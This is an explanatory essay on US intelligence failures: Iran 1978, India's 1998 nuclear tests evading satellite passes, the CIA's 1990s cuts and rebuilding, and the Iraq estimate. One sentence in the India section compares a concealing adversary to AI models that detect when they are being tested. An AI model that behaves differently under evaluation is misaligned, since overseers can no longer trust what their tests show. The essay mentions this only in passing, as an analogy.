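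On 27 September Bowie led a team that briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Its talking paper said the Shah "will probably meet the challenge" and did not mention that he might be overthrown. Two days later an interagency memorandum said he no longer seemed to be in immediate danger, but that there was "considerable question" whether he could last another 18 to 24 months. Bowie's centre decided not to follow this up because it considered the period too short. The Shah left Iran less than four months after the memorandum.

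The full estimate never appeared. In late October, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked the CIA who the Shah's opponents were and what they wanted, according to MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took for the US Intelligence*.

### Waiting for a crackdown

Devlin and Jervis found no case in which the CIA's analysts overlooked a substantial body of data. The analysts summarised field reports well and were usually gloomier than the embassy. They were misled because they already believed that the Shah was strong and his opponents were weak and divided.

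The analysts expected the Shah to use massive force if the unrest ever became dangerous. When he did not, they concluded that the unrest was not yet dangerous. Elazar had made a similar inference in Israel when he heard nothing from the special means. But the Shah was capable of doing nothing even when he was in danger. The analysts' other main assumption, that the opposition would split, was also hard to disprove, because an opposition that was still united could always split later. Only a crisis that shook the regime could prove either belief wrong.

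There were reasons to doubt that the Shah would crack down as CIA analysts expected. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, found him "tired and depressed, almost listless" in May, and visitors described him similarly for months afterwards. The CIA's daily bulletin began reporting his moods at the end of August, but nobody asked in print what they meant for the expected crackdown. American diplomats were also urging him to use as little force as possible and to continue political reform. CIA analysts were not supposed to comment on American policy. When Jervis asked them how they had reconciled the diplomats' advice with their forecast, they were startled and said they had not noticed the conflict.

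Older files would also have helped. In 1951 the embassy had described indecisiveness as a permanent part of the Shah's character. He fled during the 1953 coup that saved his throne, and in 1963 his prime minister, rather than the Shah, ordered troops to fire on Khomeini's supporters. By 1978, fifteen years of success had replaced this view of him with that of a forceful ruler.

The CIA's way of producing reports made such beliefs hard to correct. Analysts earned most credit for short items in the daily bulletin, which told readers what had just happened. From mid-1977 to November 1978 they wrote no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke the next summer. The opposition's success would have amazed him, but his colleagues had learned of it one small report at a time and grown used to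 it.

This partly resembles the Church committee's complaint about summarising, but the analysts on Iran had too little information about the people who mattered, rather than too much data from machines. Until late summer they were under no great pressure to comment on daily events, and they had time to write several long papers, including one on the religious leadership. These papers were mostly descriptive and drew few conclusions.

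### Whether spies would have seen it coming

Critics soon blamed the Carter administration's cuts to human intelligence. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, had reduced the CIA's clandestine service in 1977, but the neglect of Iran began earlier. In November 1976, officials reviewing the government's reporting from Iran were already telling the embassy to have the widest possible range of contacts. Iranian politics had been a low priority for several years, and reports based on contact with the religious opposition were very rare well before the cuts could have had much effect.

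More spies might not have helped much. Jervis argues that secrets are rarely central to revolutions. An agent or a microphone near Khomeini could have revealed his plans but not how the public would respond to them, which Khomeini himself partly misjudged. The secular opposition was as misinformed as the CIA. Jervis thinks talking to ordinary demonstrators would have been more useful, though he is unsure how much any foreigner could have learned.

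The Shah's lymphatic cancer was one secret that might have mattered. Almost nobody knew about it, and an INR report two years before his fall had described him as in fine health. A source among his doctors could have given analysts reason to doubt his resolve, but would not have told them how many Iranians would risk being shot to get rid of him.

Outsiders with fewer ties to the Shah did little better at foreseeing the crisis. Jervis knew of no other country that was deeply alarmed much before November 1978, though he could not confirm later reports that Israel had been. Most journalists predicted no more than the embassy did, and academic specialists tended to expect a liberal middle-class movement. If the listening posts had been the main cause of the American failure, outsiders with no posts to protect should have predicted events better. The comparison is imperfect because Britain and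 others had their own interests in Iran, but it suggests that the posts made a common mistake somewhat harder to correct.

### Whether policy failed more than intelligence

Washington did receive some good reporting. In 1975 the agencies had judged the Shah's regime fragile and likely to collapse under a sustained shock. The State Department's daily summary said on 29 January 1978 that his Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to notes to a House report reproduced by the Center for Israel Education (CIE). By 11 May the CIA's bulletin was warning that there seemed to be little room for compromise. Embassy officers described Khomeini's standing among the poor and explained why Islam mattered in Iranian politics, but they sent much of their reporting to Washington as airgrams, low-level dispatches that rarely reached senior officials.

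Balzer concludes that policy failed more than intelligence did. He concedes that the agencies performed badly until late summer. But by September, he argues, enough pessimism was circulating to justify rethinking American support for the Shah, and the administration held no policy meetings on Iran between late August and late October. He sees those two months as the last chance for a settlement between the Shah and the moderate opposition, whose leaders publicly sided with Khomeini in the last week of October.

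The missing meetings are strong evidence that policymakers failed too. They were busy with the Camp David peace talks between Egypt and Israel, with China and with SALT II. But they also had no clear warning to act on. INR had put its doubts in a note to an estimate that was never issued, while Bowie was telling senators that the Shah would probably cope. As Balzer admits, nobody can know whether the moderates were strong enough to make a settlement last.

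The staff of a House intelligence subcommittee reported in January 1979 that policymakers were so sure of the Shah that they had little interest in news of his opponents. "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran," one analyst told them, according to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979). The staff also blamed weak collection and analysis, which they attributed mainly to Americans having too little contact with a broad range of Iranians. Kitchens thinks this criticism is unfair, since the government had plenty of accurate information about the riots and demonstrations. Both can be right, because an agency with a full account of a riot may still not know why people joined it or whether they will come back.

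### The loss of the posts

The CIA's technicians abandoned Behshahr on 31 January 1979, the day before Khomeini returned. At Kabkan, the Americans got out in late February, after revolutionaries had held them captive. The newest equipment on the mountain, a telescope called Lazy Cat built to detect Soviet lasers aimed at American satellites, never went into service. Engineers had installed it in late 1977 but had not got its mounting and tracking system to work.

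When two American correspondents visited Behshahr in May, the air conditioning was on and machinery was humming behind locked doors. About 50 Iranian airmen were looking after the post. The 23-year-old lieutenant in charge was waiting for the two governments to decide what to do with it. Six drums for destroying documents stood unused beside the radar dome. A source told the reporters that the secret coding equipment had been "taken care of" and that the post could not be sending anything home without technicians.

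The Americans did not get the sites back. Losing them led to a major review of how well the United States could monitor the SALT treaty, and officials considered flying U-2 and other aircraft to collect some of the same signals. Washington's dependence on the posts had therefore given it a strong reason to find out how long the Shah would last, even though it was also a reason to avoid his opponents.

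## India's nuclear tests in 1998: evading a predictable satellite

Satellites need no host's permission, so the United States could not lose them to a revolution as it had lost its posts in Iran. In 1998 several of them regularly passed over Pokhran, the desert site in Rajasthan where India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. India set off three more there on 11 May and another two on 13 May. The tests ended a 24-year moratorium and seem to have surprised American officials completely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*.

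In *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004), Strobe Talbott, deputy secretary of state at the time, describes how senior U.S. officials learned of the tests on the first morning. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard about them from her deputy, who had heard from CNN. When Talbott called the CIA's deputy director for details, he found that the deputy director had not yet heard. The secretary of state and the national security adviser had also learned of the tests from CNN.

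### Why the passes were predictable

A satellite in low orbit mostly coasts, and the Earth turns beneath it at a steady rate, so anyone who has measured the orbit can calculate when the satellite will next pass over a given place. Amateurs had tracked American spy satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars, and by 1998 the orbits were on the web. Operators can change an orbit, but adjusting orbits to keep a constant watch on one target costs millions of dollars a day, according to The Week (2018).

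A week after the first tests, Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used this public data to reconstruct the coverage of Pokhran. He counted three satellites that took optical and infrared pictures and two that used radar. Together they passed over the site a dozen or more times a day, for between seven and eighteen minutes each time. But the passes came in bunches, leaving a gap of at least three hours about twice a day. The longest gap was nearly eight hours. India exploded its first three devices during a gap, 1.75 hours after one pass and 2.5 hours before the next. Thomson acknowledged that satellites the amateurs had lost track of might have filled some of the gaps.

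Geospatial World reports that the satellite photographed Pokhran only once every six to 24 hours because officials were convinced that India had no plans to test. The images might not be examined promptly, either. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, a watchdog group, told Diamond (1998) that the agencies collected far more imagery for their archives than they examined at the time.

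### What India learned in 1995

In late 1995, American satellites had detected India preparing a test at Pokhran. Analysts were watching the site closely, but the pictures were still hard to read, and one official called the evidence "clear as mud". Burr (2013) published e-mails in which officials puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the camera angle had changed.

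In December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned him that a test would backfire. The New York Times reported the preparations, and President Bill Clinton telephoned Rao. India did not test, and many observers credited the American protest. Burr thinks Rao would not have gone ahead anyway, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons.

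India also learned from the protest what American analysts looked for. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, explains that the imagery showed the vehicle and equipment movements that had given the preparations away. By using their source, the Americans exposed part of how it worked. Eli Zeira had faced a similar trade-off in Israel in 1973, when he kept the special means switched off for fear of exposing them.

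### How India hid the work

In 1998 the army engineers at Pokhran did much of their work at night. They returned heavy equipment to the same parking spots by dawn so that it would seem never to have moved. They shaped piles of sand to look like wind-blown dunes, covered the cables and replaced the native vegetation over them, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001). Clark adds that scientists travelled in small groups under false identities and wore army fatigues at the site. The teams used code words for the test shafts, such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal", in case anyone was listening.

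Very few people knew of the plan. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, neither India's president nor its defence minister knew about it. One of the scientists in charge had a daughter getting married on 27 April, and the planners avoided testing around then because his absence would have attracted attention.

Some of the tricks that writers attribute to India are doubtful. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's chronology, 11 May was simply the earliest practical date after the wedding and a foreign tour by the president. Indian newspapers suggested instead that the government had chosen May because sandstorms would blind the satellites, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told lawmakers much the same. Clark repeats an Indian press report that India staged preparations at a missile range on the east coast to draw the satellites away, but David Jeremiah, the retired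 admiral who reviewed the failure for Tenet, told reporters he would not give that story much credence.

India did some of the work during satellite passes. The engineers sealed the first shaft at 8:30 p.m. on 10 May and the second at 4 a.m. the next day, and Thomson's table shows at least five passes between those times. The work that night depended on darkness, disguise and nobody in Washington looking closely.

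### The last weekend

The satellites did record some of the preparations. One photographed bulldozers near the site on 8 May, according to Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which relays a Washington Post report. But an official told CBS News, in *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, that imagery specialists thought the recent activity looked routine.

The Independent reported that clear evidence of a test reached Washington at about midnight on Sunday 10 May. The first explosions came at 6:13 a.m. Washington time. None of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert that night. Rediff reported that an analyst noticed a picture of fences being removed shortly after 3 a.m., and that experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive and review it. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the analyst spotted suspicious activity earlier, about six hours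 before the explosions. In both accounts, an analyst found the evidence before the explosions, but no warning went out because the evidence was waiting for review.

A warning at that stage would have been tactical in Cynthia Grabo's sense, because the devices were already in the ground or on their way there. Jeremiah did not think even good intelligence would have let Washington talk India out of testing. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, also doubts it. But the United States had no plan for reassuring Pakistan after an Indian test, and she thinks earlier warning could have given it time to prepare one. Pakistan announced five tests of its own on 28 May.

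### Jeremiah's review

Tenet gave Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The report stayed secret, but Jeremiah described its findings at a press conference on 2 June, and the CIA (1998) published the transcript.

His "bottom line" concerned an assumption about India's new government. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had come to power in March under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". American officials and analysts took this for the sort of campaign promise that Western politicians drop once in office. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a CIA paper on the new government's prospects, finished on 13 April, that barely mentioned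 nuclear weapons and suggested that a change of policy was not imminent. Vajpayee had told his scientists four days earlier to fix a date for the tests.

Jeremiah also found that the agencies could collect far more pictures than their people could examine. He said a great deal was left "on the cutting room floor" each day, unseen. One analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian problem. For the review, Jeremiah had ten analysts go back over the material for about five days, and they pieced together signs that something might have been going on.

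Jeremiah called American human intelligence in general "seriously limited" because the agencies now had to cover almost the whole world instead of concentrating on Russia and China. The CIA was also shrinking in these years. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA* says Jeremiah told reporters that the agency had effectively no spies in India, a stronger claim than any in the transcript. But officials told the New York Times, in a report Rediff also relays, that the CIA had failed to recruit anyone with information on India's nuclear intentions.

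A spy would have helped only if he belonged to the small group who knew about the planned tests. Indian leaders had told American visitors that they would fully review security policy before taking any hasty step. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued on ABC (1998) that the people who said this did not know the decision to test had already been made. A spy among them could have passed the same reassurance to the CIA in good faith.

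### Concealment, too few analysts, or a fixed belief

A reporter asked Jeremiah how far the surprise was an American failure and how far an Indian success. "About equal," he said.

India's concealment helps explain why the pictures looked routine, but not why clear evidence went hours without a senior review. The concealment was also incomplete, as the bulldozers and fences show. However, Jeremiah's ten analysts already knew that India had tested. The analysts of May 1998 had to judge whether the latest activity was unusual at Pokhran, where there had been some activity since the early 1990s.

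More analysts on duty would have saved some of those hours, but perhaps not days, because the specialists who looked at the earlier activity thought it was routine. The shortage was also older than the cuts of the 1990s. American agencies had failed to foresee India's 1974 test too, and Richelson finds the official explanations for the two failures "strikingly similar". A memorandum of January 1975 already listed recommendations to pay more attention to human sources and to make sure that interpreters examined the pictures analysts had asked for. According to Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, the problem lasted partly because officials find it easier to justify expensive collection programmes than more analysts to read the results. James Schlesinger had made a similar complaint in 1971.

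The belief that India would not test probably mattered most, because it made both of the other problems worse. It affected how often satellites photographed Pokhran and whether anyone was on alert. Jeremiah thought the agencies should have looked harder once the BJP took office, even if that meant less coverage elsewhere. If the agencies had had more analysts but held the same belief, managers might well have assigned the extra people to Iraq or North Korea. Pike (1998), in *A Major Intelligence Failure*, argued that Washington should have expected both a test and an attempt to hide it.

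The belief that India would not test was understandable. Indian governments had considered testing in 1982 or 1983, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and had held back every time. Pakistan wrote to Washington on 3 April 1998 to warn of an Indian test, but Jeremiah told reporters that Pakistan had been giving such warnings since about 1974. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, thought India's capability was too poor for its scientists to want a test. Outsiders made the same mistake, as they had over Iran. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear".

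But Vajpayee's own record should have counted for more than his predecessors' restraint. He had authorised a test in 1996, during his first term as prime minister, and called it off only because his government was about to fall after less than two weeks. That August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?", and the American embassy reported that he and his party seemed to favour testing. On 28 March 1998 his new coalition won its vote of confidence, which removed the obstacle that had stopped him in 1996.

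Fair adds that India's reasons for waiting had weakened. Its scientists feared that a treaty banning nuclear tests would soon make testing much more difficult, a fear that the American officials she interviewed in 1999 had played down. She concludes that the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, in which Washington expected the decision to test but not the date.

### What the success of 1995 was worth

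Richelson suggests that the success of 1995 may have helped convince American analysts that India would not go through with a test. That success was a poor guide to what the satellites would show in 1998. In 1996, American intelligence had noticed activity at Pokhran but missed that the Indians had put at least one nuclear device in a shaft. Nobody in Washington knew about the miss at the time, so it could not lower anyone's confidence. An agency that judges its coverage by the preparations it has caught will tend to overrate that coverage.

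India's adaptation made the satellites' past record of detecting test preparations even less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1998 put the chance of a test at 30 percent and thought the satellites would reveal nine out of ten sets of preparations. If false alarms are negligible, pictures that showed nothing unusual should have lowered the estimate to about 4 percent. If India had learned to hide seven out of ten, the same pictures should have lowered it only to about 23 percent. The cameras could be working as well as ever in both cases, and the analyst could not tell which case applied from the satellites' record before India changed its methods. The same problem arises with anything that can learn how others watch it, including AI models that can pick up signs that they are being tested.

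Jeremiah recommended looking for new signs once the old ones had become known, and not revealing every source when confronting a government. Clark proposes that analysts treat any source the other side understands as a possible channel for deception, and that when a government promises not to do something, they look for evidence that it will. The second rule helps analysts decide when to look harder, but not whether to believe the promise. In 1995, India's foreign minister denied that his country was preparing a test. The preparations were real, but India did not go ahead with the test then.

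## The CIA's cuts of the 1990s and the cost of rebuilding

David Jeremiah's review of the Indian tests described agencies that had too few people for the number of countries they now had to watch, and that had been losing people for most of the decade. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Congress and the White House cut spending on defence and intelligence, and politicians called the savings the "peace dividend". The public record of the following years is unusually full, and it shows how long an agency takes to recover what it has cut.

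### What the agencies lost

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified in March 2004 to the 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. He said the intelligence agencies together lost nearly one in four of their positions during the 1990s. The CIA lost 16 percent of its staff, and its budget fell by 18 percent after inflation. The CIA's clandestine service lost 20 percent of its staff, according to its head, Pavitt (2004), in *Written Statement for the Record of James L. Pavitt*.

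Tenet called the loss of people "devastating", particularly for all-source analysis and human collection, because these activities need the most staff. A satellite already in orbit can keep taking pictures while the workforce shrinks, even if fewer people look at them, but an agent abroad is little use without a case officer to meet him. By the mid-1990s the CIA had almost stopped recruiting case officers and analysts. The 9/11 Commission found that the worst year for the clandestine service was 1995, when only 25 trainees became officers.

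Much of the damage from a hiring pause comes years later, because a recruit to the clandestine service needs five to seven years of training, language study and experience to become fully effective. People the CIA did not hire in 1995 would have reached that point between 2000 and 2002. The agencies also shrank mainly by waiting for people to leave. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, thinks this made the losses worse than the totals suggest. She writes in *I Spy a Problem* (2023) that managers did not choose the best people to keep or make sure that important skills and regions stayed covered.

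Congress and successive administrations expected the agencies to cope by "surging", which meant moving officers from across the service to whatever crisis came up. The 9/11 Commission found that many of the officers sent to crises in the Balkans or Africa knew little about them. Meanwhile, some parts of the world had partial coverage or none. The CIA also came to depend more on friendly foreign services for information it could no longer collect itself.

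Technical collection suffered too, so the decade's cuts did not simply favour machines over spies. The National Security Agency hired no new technologists in the mid-1990s, while communications were changing faster than ever, and Tenet later had to find money to replace ageing satellites.

There is some evidence, however, that spending on technology displaced staff. Demand for imagery rose sharply after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agencies also had to intercept digital communications while still covering older radio systems. The 9/11 Commission found that both demands made it more urgent to plan new satellites, whose cost squeezed the rest of the intelligence budget. The agencies cut operators and analysts as a result. But the commission did not say how many jobs the agencies cut to pay for satellites, and some reformers in the mid-1990s complained that payroll costs were crowding out spending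 on new technology.

### What the agencies knew before 11 September

The September 11 attacks killed 2,977 people. The House and Senate intelligence committees investigated first. According to their Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), the agencies had gathered a great deal of valuable intelligence about bin Laden, but none of it gave the time, place and nature of the attacks. They also had information that was clearly relevant to the attacks, especially when taken together.

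The CIA had human sources on terrorism before September 11, but none of them got inside the plot. In his *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), Tenet counted more than 70 sources and sub-sources, 25 of them working inside Afghanistan, where bin Laden was based. The number of agents working against terrorism had grown by more than half between 1999 and 2001.

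Staff members at the 9/11 Commission's *Tenth Public Hearing* (2004) explained how hard such sources were to find. Many of the best were volunteers who approached American officials, often at embassies. Only about one volunteer in ten had anything of value, and the CIA had to spend time and take risks to distinguish these from fabricators and double agents.

Foreign intelligence services were the other main source of human reporting. In 1999 Germany gave the CIA a man's first name, Marwan, and a telephone number in the United Arab Emirates. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center pursued the lead briefly and did not ask any other American agency for help. The man was Marwan al-Shehhi, who later flew an airliner into the south tower of the World Trade Center.

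Few Americans had the languages to do this work. American universities awarded a total of six undergraduate degrees in Arabic in 2002. Native speakers were often also hard to hire, because the CIA's security rules discouraged anyone who was foreign-born or had many relatives abroad. New case officers therefore tended to resemble the existing ones, who were good at recruiting officials and working with foreign services but poorly equipped to find agents inside a terrorist network.

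The agencies also failed to make full use of what they intercepted. They learned that someone named "Khaled", in an unknown location, had been in touch with a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They reported some of this but held back the rest, partly because they wrongly judged it unrelated to terrorism. According to the Joint Inquiry, they worked out only after the attacks that the caller was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, and that he had been living in the United States.

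Analysts were scarce as well. The 9/11 Commission staff reported that by 1998 one of the few analysts working on bin Laden had written a long paper about his organisation. Her supervisor did not think it publishable and divided the subject into four papers for four other analysts. Two of these took more than two years to appear, and the other two were still unfinished on 11 September. In July 2001 the Counterterrorist Center created a branch of about ten analysts to study long-term patterns, and its new chief started work on 10 September.

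The center also neglected the methods that Cold War analysts had developed for detecting a surprise attack. Those analysts imagined how an enemy might strike, listed the signs that should appear beforehand and asked collectors to look for them. Nobody at the center did this for hijacked aircraft used as weapons. If anyone had, they would probably have seen that the plotters needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was a sign to watch for. In late August 2001 Tenet received a briefing about a man arrested in Minnesota, headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no evident effect on warning.

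### Whether more people would have stopped the attacks

Zegart argues that money had little to do with the failure. Her best evidence is how the CIA handled al-Mihdhar and a second hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA watched an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia that both men attended. It learned al-Mihdhar's full name and passport number, and that he had an American visa. By March it knew that al-Hazmi had already entered the United States. Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information, but for about a year and a half nobody told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or put the men on the State Department's watchlist, which would have barred them from entering the country.

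The CIA had never routinely watchlisted al-Qaeda suspects. It gave its staff no formal training in watchlisting, and one officer told investigators that he did not think it was his unit's job. When the CIA finally alerted the FBI to the two men on 23 August 2001, the bureau marked the search "routine" and gave it to a junior agent in one of its 56 field offices. The men had lived in San Diego for months under their own names, one of them was listed in the telephone directory, and they had been in contact with an FBI informant.

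Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or FBI might have penetrated the plot and possibly stopped it, and blames organisational weaknesses every time. She doubts that unlimited resources would have changed the handling of these two men. Her argument is persuasive for that episode, since the agencies already had the men's names. It is less persuasive for the unfinished papers on bin Laden, which a few more analysts might have finished.

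Counterterrorism grew while the rest of the CIA shrank, which also weakens the budget explanation. The Counterterrorist Center's resources nearly quadrupled between 1990 and 1999, and by August 2001 the CIA had the equivalent of 700 officers working on terrorism. The cuts did not hit this work directly, but they could still have hurt it by leaving fewer experienced people to transfer into it.

Tenet and Pavitt also had an interest in stressing the cuts, because doing so put much of the blame on Congress and earlier administrations. But the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2015), written ten years before its release, concluded that on certain issues the agency and its officers had not done their jobs satisfactorily. It recommended that a board of outsiders review some individuals' performance.

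An attempted bombing in 2009 suggests the limits of what money could fix. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode. Intelligence budgets had grown greatly since 2001, and Congress had created a National Counterterrorism Center to bring together information on terrorists. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), analysts at both the center and the CIA had access to the relevant information beforehand. Nobody put it together, partly because watchlist staff had not searched every database available to them.

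### How long the rebuilding took

The CIA began to rebuild its clandestine service before the attacks of September 2001. In 1998 Tenet persuaded the administration and Congress to support a long-term programme, and that autumn he asked for more than $2 billion extra a year for the intelligence agencies. He got only a small part of it. After the attacks, money arrived quickly, and Pavitt could hire hundreds of additional staff.

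But in April 2004, Tenet told the commission that the country would need "another five years of work to have the kind of clandestine service" it required. Several commissioners were dismayed, and one said, "I wonder whether we have five years," according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Panel Finds CIA Slow to See Looming Threat From Al Qaeda*.

An example shows why Tenet's estimate was reasonable. Apart from the training time, the numbers are invented. Suppose a clandestine service once had 1,000 fully trained officers and now has 800. It loses 40 a year to retirement and resignation. During the lean years it hired 20 recruits a year, and each takes six years to train, so 120 people are in training. The director then doubles recruitment to 40 a year.

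For the next six years, only people hired in the lean years finish training. The service gains 20 trained officers a year and loses 40, so it ends up with 680, fewer than when the rebuilding began. After that, the doubled recruitment produces 40 trained officers a year, which only replaces the 40 it loses, so the number stays at 680.

Suppose the director quadruples recruitment instead, to 80 a year. The service still falls to 680 trained officers after six years, because none of the new recruits has finished training. It then grows by 40 a year and gets back to 1,000 after another eight years, fourteen years after the director raised recruitment.

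| | At the start | After six years, hiring 40 a year | After six years, hiring 80 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained officers | 800 | 680 | 680 |
| Recruits in training | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Total staff | 920 | 920 | 1,160 |
| Share still in training | 13% | 26% | 41% |

Total staff is a poor measure of recovery in this example. With 80 recruits a year, it grows by about a quarter while the number of trained officers falls by 15 percent. The example is too optimistic in some ways, since it assumes that every recruit completes the training and that teaching them takes no time from experienced officers' other work.

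Tenet forecast that recovery would come in 2009, eleven years after the rebuilding programme began and fourteen after the low point of 1995. The number of case officers is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the CIA met his forecast. Pavitt said only that he had fewer case officers working on terrorism worldwide than the FBI had officers in New York City.

Translation recovered faster in some places because agencies could hire contractors. The FBI had about 1,200 linguists by April 2004, two thirds of them contractors, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. But eight years after the attacks, The Washington Times (2009) reported that the intelligence agencies were still short of translators.

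Nobody can reliably say how much the rebuilding cost. Zegart estimates that total American intelligence spending rose by 49 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2022, but that also paid for satellites, drones and two wars. Even the Joint Inquiry's investigators, who had access to secret budgets in 2002, found it difficult to establish what the agencies spent on particular problems. They noted that the CIA had to reconstruct by hand how its officers had divided their time. The damage from the cuts also includes whatever the agency did badly before it recovered, and it was still rebuilding when it misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002.

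### Budgets, targets and technology

The cuts came as the agencies' targets were changing. Soviet forces communicated through a rigid and predictable chain of command, and analysts could spend whole careers learning how it worked. Al-Qaeda was a loose network whose members used commercial phones and the internet. An expert on Soviet missiles would have been little help in finding al-Mihdhar, so the CIA had never had some of the expertise it needed in 2001. The satellites that had revealed so much about the Soviet Union were also of limited use for tracking individuals.

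It is therefore impossible to say how much shrinking budgets, new targets and a preference for technology each contributed to the weakness of 2001. A fair test would need a similar agency that faced al-Qaeda with its staff intact, and there wasn't one. Zegart's comparison of the tightly funded 1990s with the better-funded years afterwards comes closest. Agencies adapted badly in both periods, which suggests that money was not enough. The cuts may still have done harm, because an agency can need both money and better organisation.

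The new money also concentrated the agencies' work on terrorism. By 2004 the clandestine service devoted more than half of its funding and about 30 percent of its people to it. Zegart argues that by the time the agencies had become skilled at fighting al-Qaeda, rival powers, chiefly China, had become the main threat. The House committee likewise found that efforts against foreign spies had fallen behind during two decades of fighting terrorism. Some of what the CIA rebuilt after 2001 was therefore no longer what it most needed, and it had to start the slow work of building expertise again on other targets.

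### American human intelligence since 2025

At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, John Ratcliffe, the incoming CIA director, said that human intelligence collection "isn't where it needs to be". In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes that May, a former official said the CIA's recruitment of new agents had fallen by a double-digit percentage since 2019. One senior official, however, said that human collection on China, the CIA's top target, had "greatly improved".

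Officials attribute this decline mainly to causes other than budget cuts. The pandemic of 2020 emptied the streets and stopped the social gatherings where case officers meet potential agents. Street cameras, phone tracking and biometric border checks now make it hard for an officer to travel or meet anyone unnoticed. A hostile service can use AI to search old camera footage and discover a meeting months later. Starting in 2010, China also destroyed much of the CIA's network there, executing or imprisoning as many as two dozen agents. Some former officers blame hasty recruiting in the past, and others blame risk-averse managers at headquarters.

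Officials quoted in the same report say that intercepted communications contribute to at least 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily brief, the classified summary that the agencies prepare each morning. The House Intelligence Committee says that more than 60 percent of the articles draw at least partly on Section 702 alone, a law that lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad by compelling American communications companies to help. The committee also attributes 20 percent of the brief to open sources, such as social media and commercial data.

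These figures do not show how much human sources contribute, because one article can draw on several kinds of source and a count of articles does not measure how much each one mattered. Some intercepts also depend on spies. A former senior official told the Post that the CIA's ideal recruit in the Chinese embassy in Washington would be the code clerk rather than the ambassador, because a clerk can give American eavesdroppers a way into the embassy's systems.

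The figures do show how much the agencies depend on one programme. Like the listening posts in Iran, it needs continuing permission, in this case from Congress. The law behind Section 702 had expired by the time the committee reported in August 2026, but collection was continuing under a court certification that runs to mid-March 2027. The committee warned of a possible "catastrophic loss of capability".

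Meanwhile the agencies have been shrinking again. In February 2025 the CIA sent another government office an unclassified email, to comply with a downsizing order, that listed the first names and last initials of everyone it had hired in the previous two years. Former officials feared that this had exposed dozens of young officers, many of them hired to work on China. One former official said that many of these officers had their assignments put on hold.

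In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks to coordinate the agencies, announced cuts of its own. It closed a group that studied long-term trends and merged much of its centre on weapons proliferation and biological threats into other offices. The House committee agreed that the office had grown too large, but noted concerns that the cuts could damage the office's work overseeing and integrating the agencies.

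The committee also warned more broadly that recent downsizing, combined with the shift towards China and Russia, risks "atrophying expertise" on places that get little attention until a crisis. It repeated the 9/11 Commission's point that expanding such expertise takes "not just money, but time". It also found that some agencies still restrict who can see their information, 25 years after the attacks. Among other things, it recommends adopting AI faster for collection, analysis and warning, with human oversight.

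To shorten the wait for experts, the committee suggested reconsidering a reserve of former intelligence employees whom the government could recall in an emergency. Congress authorised one in 2004. Former officers would already know the work, and might be less attached to the agencies' current assumptions. But a reserve would help less with subjects in which the agencies never trained enough people.

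## Iraq's weapons in 2002: misread images and a lying source

On 1 October 2002, four years into the CIA's rebuilding of its clandestine service, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq that became one of their best-known mistakes. They judged that Saddam Hussein's government had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more, had resumed producing chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the United States invaded in March 2003, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not tried to restart the nuclear programme. The only chemical weapons the group found dated from before 1991.

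Two American inquiries reconstructed what had happened from secret files and interviews. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) covers the evidence behind each judgment. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, called the intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as the Arms Control Association reported. The commission's *Case Study* (2005) sets out its findings on Iraq.

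The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on going to war. The officials in charge would have preferred about three months. They skipped the usual review by outside experts, which one of them later said would only have been "an amen chorus". He was probably right that the experts would have agreed with the estimate, since other countries' services also believed Iraq had the weapons.

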